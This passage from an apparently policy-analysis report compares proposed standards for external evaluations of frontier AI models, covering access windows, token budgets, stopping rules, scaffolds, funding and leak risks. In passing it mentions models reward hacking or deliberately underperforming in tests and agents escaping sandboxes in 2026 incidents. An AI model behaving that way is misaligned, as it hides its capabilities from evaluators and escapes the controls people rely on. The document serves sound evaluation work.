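- engineering support, including for finding and fixing software bugs and refusals that would lower a score artificially
- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its reasoning and internal data

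The duty is to allow enough time for competent work, and the 20 days are only an example. A developer could defend ten days for a simple test that the evaluator has run many times, while an evaluator who has to build a new test could ask for more than 20. In the earlier example, one pass through AISI's hacking suite took nine days with 20 parallel sessions. Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, which would allow time for a trial pass, a final pass and ten days to read transcripts and write the report.

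The wording doesn't specify a figure for the compute budget, but it still rules out some arrangements. For example, a developer that supplied billions of free tokens but limited evaluators to one run at a time would not be allowing for parallel execution.

Signatories also agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation. It must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model and how customers are likely to use it, with an equivalent scaffold or tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practice with this part of the Code. It notes flexible token limits in hacking tests, so at least some developers already adapt the budget to the task.

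The Code describes outsiders who might attack the developer as about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million for one operation, but it gives no figure for what attackers might spend on running a model. At AISI's maximum of $60 for a run of 50 million tokens, $1 million would buy more than 16,000 runs. Real attackers would spend much of the money on staff, but a test that costs a few thousand dollars in tokens is still small compared with that budget.

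Signing the Code is voluntary. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can comply with the Act in other ways. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the underlying rules, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may nevertheless influence what people expect of developers worldwide.

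A signatory can go without external evaluators only if it has searched early for qualified ones and found none, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. In the first case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty. In the second, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the older one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. In hacking tests, newer models gain more than older ones from a large token budget, so a small cap on these benchmarks could hide the difference between the two models and remove the requirement for an external evaluation.

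The Code also protects evaluators' private tasks. Developers may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. METR had no such guarantee for the endpoint it used to read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning.

### What evaluators, developers and governments have proposed

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* introduces the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations. The forum has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Under the standard, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own results and known weaknesses. If users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to do so too.

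Charnock and colleagues think that neither AEF-1 nor the EU's code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can query the model, including a version without safety training, read its reasoning, and switch its filters on and off. The second adds fine-tuning and the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The third gives access to the model's internal computations. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third.

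They regard the first level as the minimum a signatory of the Code must provide. Every access window in the earlier table is too short to meet it.

None of the three levels includes a compute budget, so two evaluators at the same level could have 1 million and 100 million tokens per run. Charnock and colleagues also place the detailed design of the developer's scaffold at the third level, although outsiders can already use and inspect OpenAI's Codex, which is open source. They suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples. This probably helps most with short answers. Success in a long agent run depends on hundreds of calls and on what the tools return, so the probability of a single token isn't very informative.

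*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of whole companies, ranked by how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve. It recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It also recommends that the leading developers soon move to the second, which relies less on the company's own statements. The top two levels, including one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

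Developers have been more cautious about minimum conditions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes members' practices without prescribing standards. It recommends giving outsiders only the information they need, and leaves computing resources and funding to future work.

OpenAI's proposal is more specific about what evaluators should report. OpenAI wants each report to state the claim being tested, the kind of tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the scaffold, the tools and the safeguards. The report should also give the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the running time, the cost and, where possible, the cost per success. Evaluators should explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators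 should describe the result as a lower bound.

Nearly everything on this list describes the evaluator's choices. The list leaves out the length of the access window, the rate limit and who supplied the tokens, all of which depend on the developer. A reader could learn that an evaluator stopped every run at 10 million tokens but not that the developer's rate limit made longer runs impossible.

Joint guidance from nine national governments and the EU mostly leaves out agents. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026 and covers tests that software can grade, such as questions with set answers. For agents, it refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of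 its advice also applies to agents, such as starting with small trial runs, keeping complete logs and recording which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers.

The table shows how far these documents go on each condition.

| Document | Tools | Scaffold | Tokens | Time | Attempts | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | Match expected use | Match expected use and attackers' skill | "Adequate", no figure | 20 business days for most tests | Re-runs, no figure | Model report to the EU's AI Office |
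| Charnock and colleagues | Information from level 1 | Detailed design at level 3 | None set | At least 20 business days, more at level 3 | None set | Common terms for access |
| Frontier Model Forum | None set | None set | Left to future work | None set | Repeat important tests where feasible | Methods, results and limitations |
| OpenAI | What a capable user would have | Strongest credible one, with Codex as a baseline | What a capable user would spend | None set | None set | Detailed list of test conditions |
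| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Agents out of scope | Agents out of scope | Balance against cost | None set | Several per item | Full logs and settings |

### A fixed budget or a stopping rule

A fixed token budget keeps scores comparable, and developers and evaluators can easily write it into a contract and check it afterwards. But no single budget suits every field. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, scores on medical conversations levelled off within 16,000 tokens, while scores on hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million.

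Evaluators could instead raise the token budget until the capability curve flattens. Suppose an evaluator using AISI's hacking suite keeps doubling the budget until the score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 runs, the evaluator would stop after a doubling that adds at most one success. If the score is actually rising by 5 points per tenfold increase, a doubling has only about a 3% chance of adding so few successes and making the evaluator stop too early. If the rise is 2 points, the chance is 37%. With 100 runs, even a 5-point rise would look flat 22% of the time. These figures assume that late successes are independent. If they cluster in a few tasks, stopping too early is more likely.

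The rule also does not limit total token use. If 150 runs are still unfinished at a cap of 50 million tokens per run, doubling the cap could use another 7.5 billion tokens, and doubling it again another 15 billion.

A test's compute budget could be capped at what attackers can afford, in line with the EU's code, which asks developers to match the relevant attackers. Irregular's upper figure for one criminal operation is $1,000. At $60 per 50 million tokens, that would buy about 830 million tokens, enough for 16 full runs of 50 million tokens each.

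A standard could start from the "minimum informative budgets" that AISI is trying to define. It could require at least that budget for a given set of tasks and scaffold, so that each evaluator wouldn't have to work out the minimum again. 16,000 tokens might already be enough for medical questions like those in HealthBench, while the minimum for hacking is still unknown but higher than 50 million tokens.

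A workable rule would probably set a starting budget, double it while the score keeps rising, and stop at a limit based on the threat. If the score is still rising at that limit, evaluators would follow OpenAI's advice and report it as a lower bound.

### The developer's scaffold as a floor

OpenAI requests a baseline in Codex because it expects users to work with the model that way. The EU's code supports this reasoning by requiring tests to match the expected use. The obvious objection is that a developer should not choose the tool used to test its own product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's approach.

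A baseline still lets an evaluator run both Codex and its own scaffold and report both scores. One extra run on each of AISI's 71 tasks would add 20% to a test of 355 runs. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows why the second scaffold matters, because the model's time horizon in Codex was less than half its time horizon in METR's own scaffold. An evaluator should also fix the version of Codex before the test, because an update partway through would make the runs hard to compare.

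Reporting only the higher of the two scores would bias the result upward. If both scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will exceed the true value by about 1.7 points on average. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of tasks to choose the scaffold and a different set to compute the final score.

The international network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for such tuning, but says the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. In a suite of 71 tasks, that split would leave 14 to 21 for the final score, so each would count for 5 to 7 percentage points. METR's separate set of development tasks suits small agent suites better because it leaves the whole suite for scoring.

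The conditions an evaluator needs also depend on the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum separates tests that confirm a developer's results from tests that use different methods to look for what the developer missed. An evaluator needs the developer's scaffold and nearly the same model to confirm a result, but needs the freedom to use a different setup to look for missed abilities.

### Who pays for the tokens

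Under the EU's Code, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but the developer must also give the evaluator adequate compute. The Code doesn't specify whether free compute counts as financial dependence, but the two provisions are compatible only if it doesn't.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board.

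Independent funding would solve only part of the problem. If a foundation paid for METR's tokens, METR would still have to get them from the developer, because nobody else can run an unreleased model. The developer could still slow the test by lowering the rate limit. It would help more if the developer and evaluator agreed in writing on the number of tokens and the rate limit before the first result, and published both with the report. The evaluator would then not have to worry that the developer might withhold the remaining tokens after an unwelcome early finding.

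### Security and leaks

Developers have good reasons to limit some kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with token probabilities might work out details of a model's design. A dishonest evaluator could carry out a real attack with a model that has no safeguards, and an honest one could leak what it learns or take it to a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any.

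Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and document rooms on the company's premises. A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators study it through a restricted connection. Setting up these measures takes staff time, and some of the newer privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for regular use.

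The objection is much weaker against larger token budgets. An evaluator who is already allowed to query a model learns little about its design from running it for 50 million tokens instead of 5 million. Longer runs give an agent more time to get out of a sandbox, as happened in the 2026 incidents, but isolation and monitoring address that risk more directly than a small budget would.

Secrecy is also a poor reason to leave the budget out of a report, because a token cap, time limit or number of attempts is of almost no use to an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, recommends openness about a test's purpose and methods while withholding details such as dangerous biological data or ways around safeguards.

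### Standards that age within months

If a model's time horizon grows 24-fold in a year, as in the earlier example, tasks at the new horizon would need 9 to 24 times as many tokens, based on the relation AISI found between human time and tokens. A cap of 50 million tokens would then have to rise to between 460 million and 1.2 billion. The increase would be smaller, by an unknown amount, because newer models use fewer tokens for the same hacking task.

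NIST's outline for its planned general standard for testing AI proposes a broad framework without specific methods, because the field is changing so fast. The EU's code also avoids detail by using terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art". These terms will not go out of date, but they make it hard for an evaluator to show that a developer has broken a rule.

Standard-setters could keep the duty in the main text and put the figures in an annex with an expiry date. After that date, evaluators would have to test a figure on a current model before using it again. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audit results, which can become misleading within days or weeks. Each result would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one changed.

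### Small evaluators

High minimum budgets could leave external testing to a few wealthy organisations. The international network acknowledges that many outside evaluators have limited resources. It leaves open whether cheaper tests are acceptable and what these evaluators should do first. UK AISI reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute, recommends first considering whether a test is relevant to a decision.

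Evaluators can learn something about large budgets with fewer tokens by continuing a random sample of stopped runs, as described earlier. If an evaluator stopped most of AISI's 355 runs at 10 million tokens and continued 50 unfinished ones to 50 million, the test would use at most 5.55 billion tokens, less than a third of what it could use if every run were allowed 50 million. If 5 of the 50 then succeeded, the evaluator could estimate that 10% of unfinished runs would succeed with the larger budget, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 22%. That is too imprecise for a close comparison between two models, but it would show that the smaller cap understates what the model can do.

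A minimum budget also isn't necessary for every finding. If an agent uses 2 million tokens to break into a test network, and the evaluator has checked that it didn't cheat, the result is good evidence however small the budget was. An evaluator needs a large budget to support a claim that a model cannot do something. A standard that applied its minimum only to such claims would leave small evaluators free to look for dangerous abilities and report the ones they find.

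Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack some of the necessary expertise could subcontract work or form consortia. Small evaluators could likewise share a sandbox, a scaffold and the developer's token allowance, though a fault in the shared scaffold would then affect all their results.

### A sample configuration for a hacking test

The following configuration illustrates how the ideas above could apply to a suite of 71 tasks, the size of AISI's. No organisation has proposed it in this form. The last column shows which fields a standard could fix today.

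| Field | Setting in the illustration | Can a standard fix it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The most that a well-equipped criminal group could do with the model | Yes, every report can name its claim |
| Model | Release candidate with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Yes |
| Tools | Command line, Python and a mirror of public software packages | Partly, because tasks need different tools |
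| Network | Simulated internet, with an escape test before the first run | Yes |
| Scaffold | Evaluator's best on separate tasks, with compaction, plus one run per task in the developer's own | The method, but not the product |
| Tokens | 50 million per run, counting all tokens | Only with an expiry date |
| Stopping rule | Double the cap once if two or more runs succeed in the second half of the budget | The form, but not the threshold |
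| Attempts | 5 per task, and 59 on two tasks that would decide the risk judgement | Only for a stated level of confidence |
| Time per run | 36 hours of working time | No, it depends on the token budget and the endpoint |
| Access window | 20 business days | Yes, as a default |
| Rate limit | 4.2 million tokens a minute, for 60 parallel runs | The formula, but not the figure |
| Scoring | Separate counts for unfinished runs, with human review of late successes and suspected cheating | Yes |
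| Reporting | Capability curve, cost per success, access window, rate limit and source of the tokens | Yes |

The test has 534 runs: 355 in the evaluator's scaffold, 71 in the developer's and 108 extra attempts on the two decisive tasks. With 60 parallel sessions and 12 hours per run, they would take four and a half days. The tokens would cost about $5,300 at AISI's average price per run and $32,000 at its maximum. If 200 runs were unfinished and the evaluator doubled the cap, continuing them would take two more days and cost up to $12,000 more in tokens.

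The main test therefore fits into one of the four weeks. The evaluator could use the first week for setting up and choosing the scaffold, the third for repairs and repeated runs, and the fourth for reading transcripts and writing. If the rate limit allowed only 20 parallel runs, the main test would take about two weeks, or nearly three with the doubled cap, leaving little time to repeat anything.

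The token budget, running time and number of parallel runs determine the rate limit an evaluation needs. A standard could require developers to provide that rate, even if nobody can say today what next year's token budget should be.

The 59 attempts come from the earlier calculation for ruling out a 5% success rate, but someone first has to decide that 5% is the level that matters. For an attacker who can try hundreds of targets, 1% might be enough, and ruling that out would take 299 attempts per task. At AISI's maximum price, that would cost about $18,000 per task, compared with $3,500 for 59 attempts.
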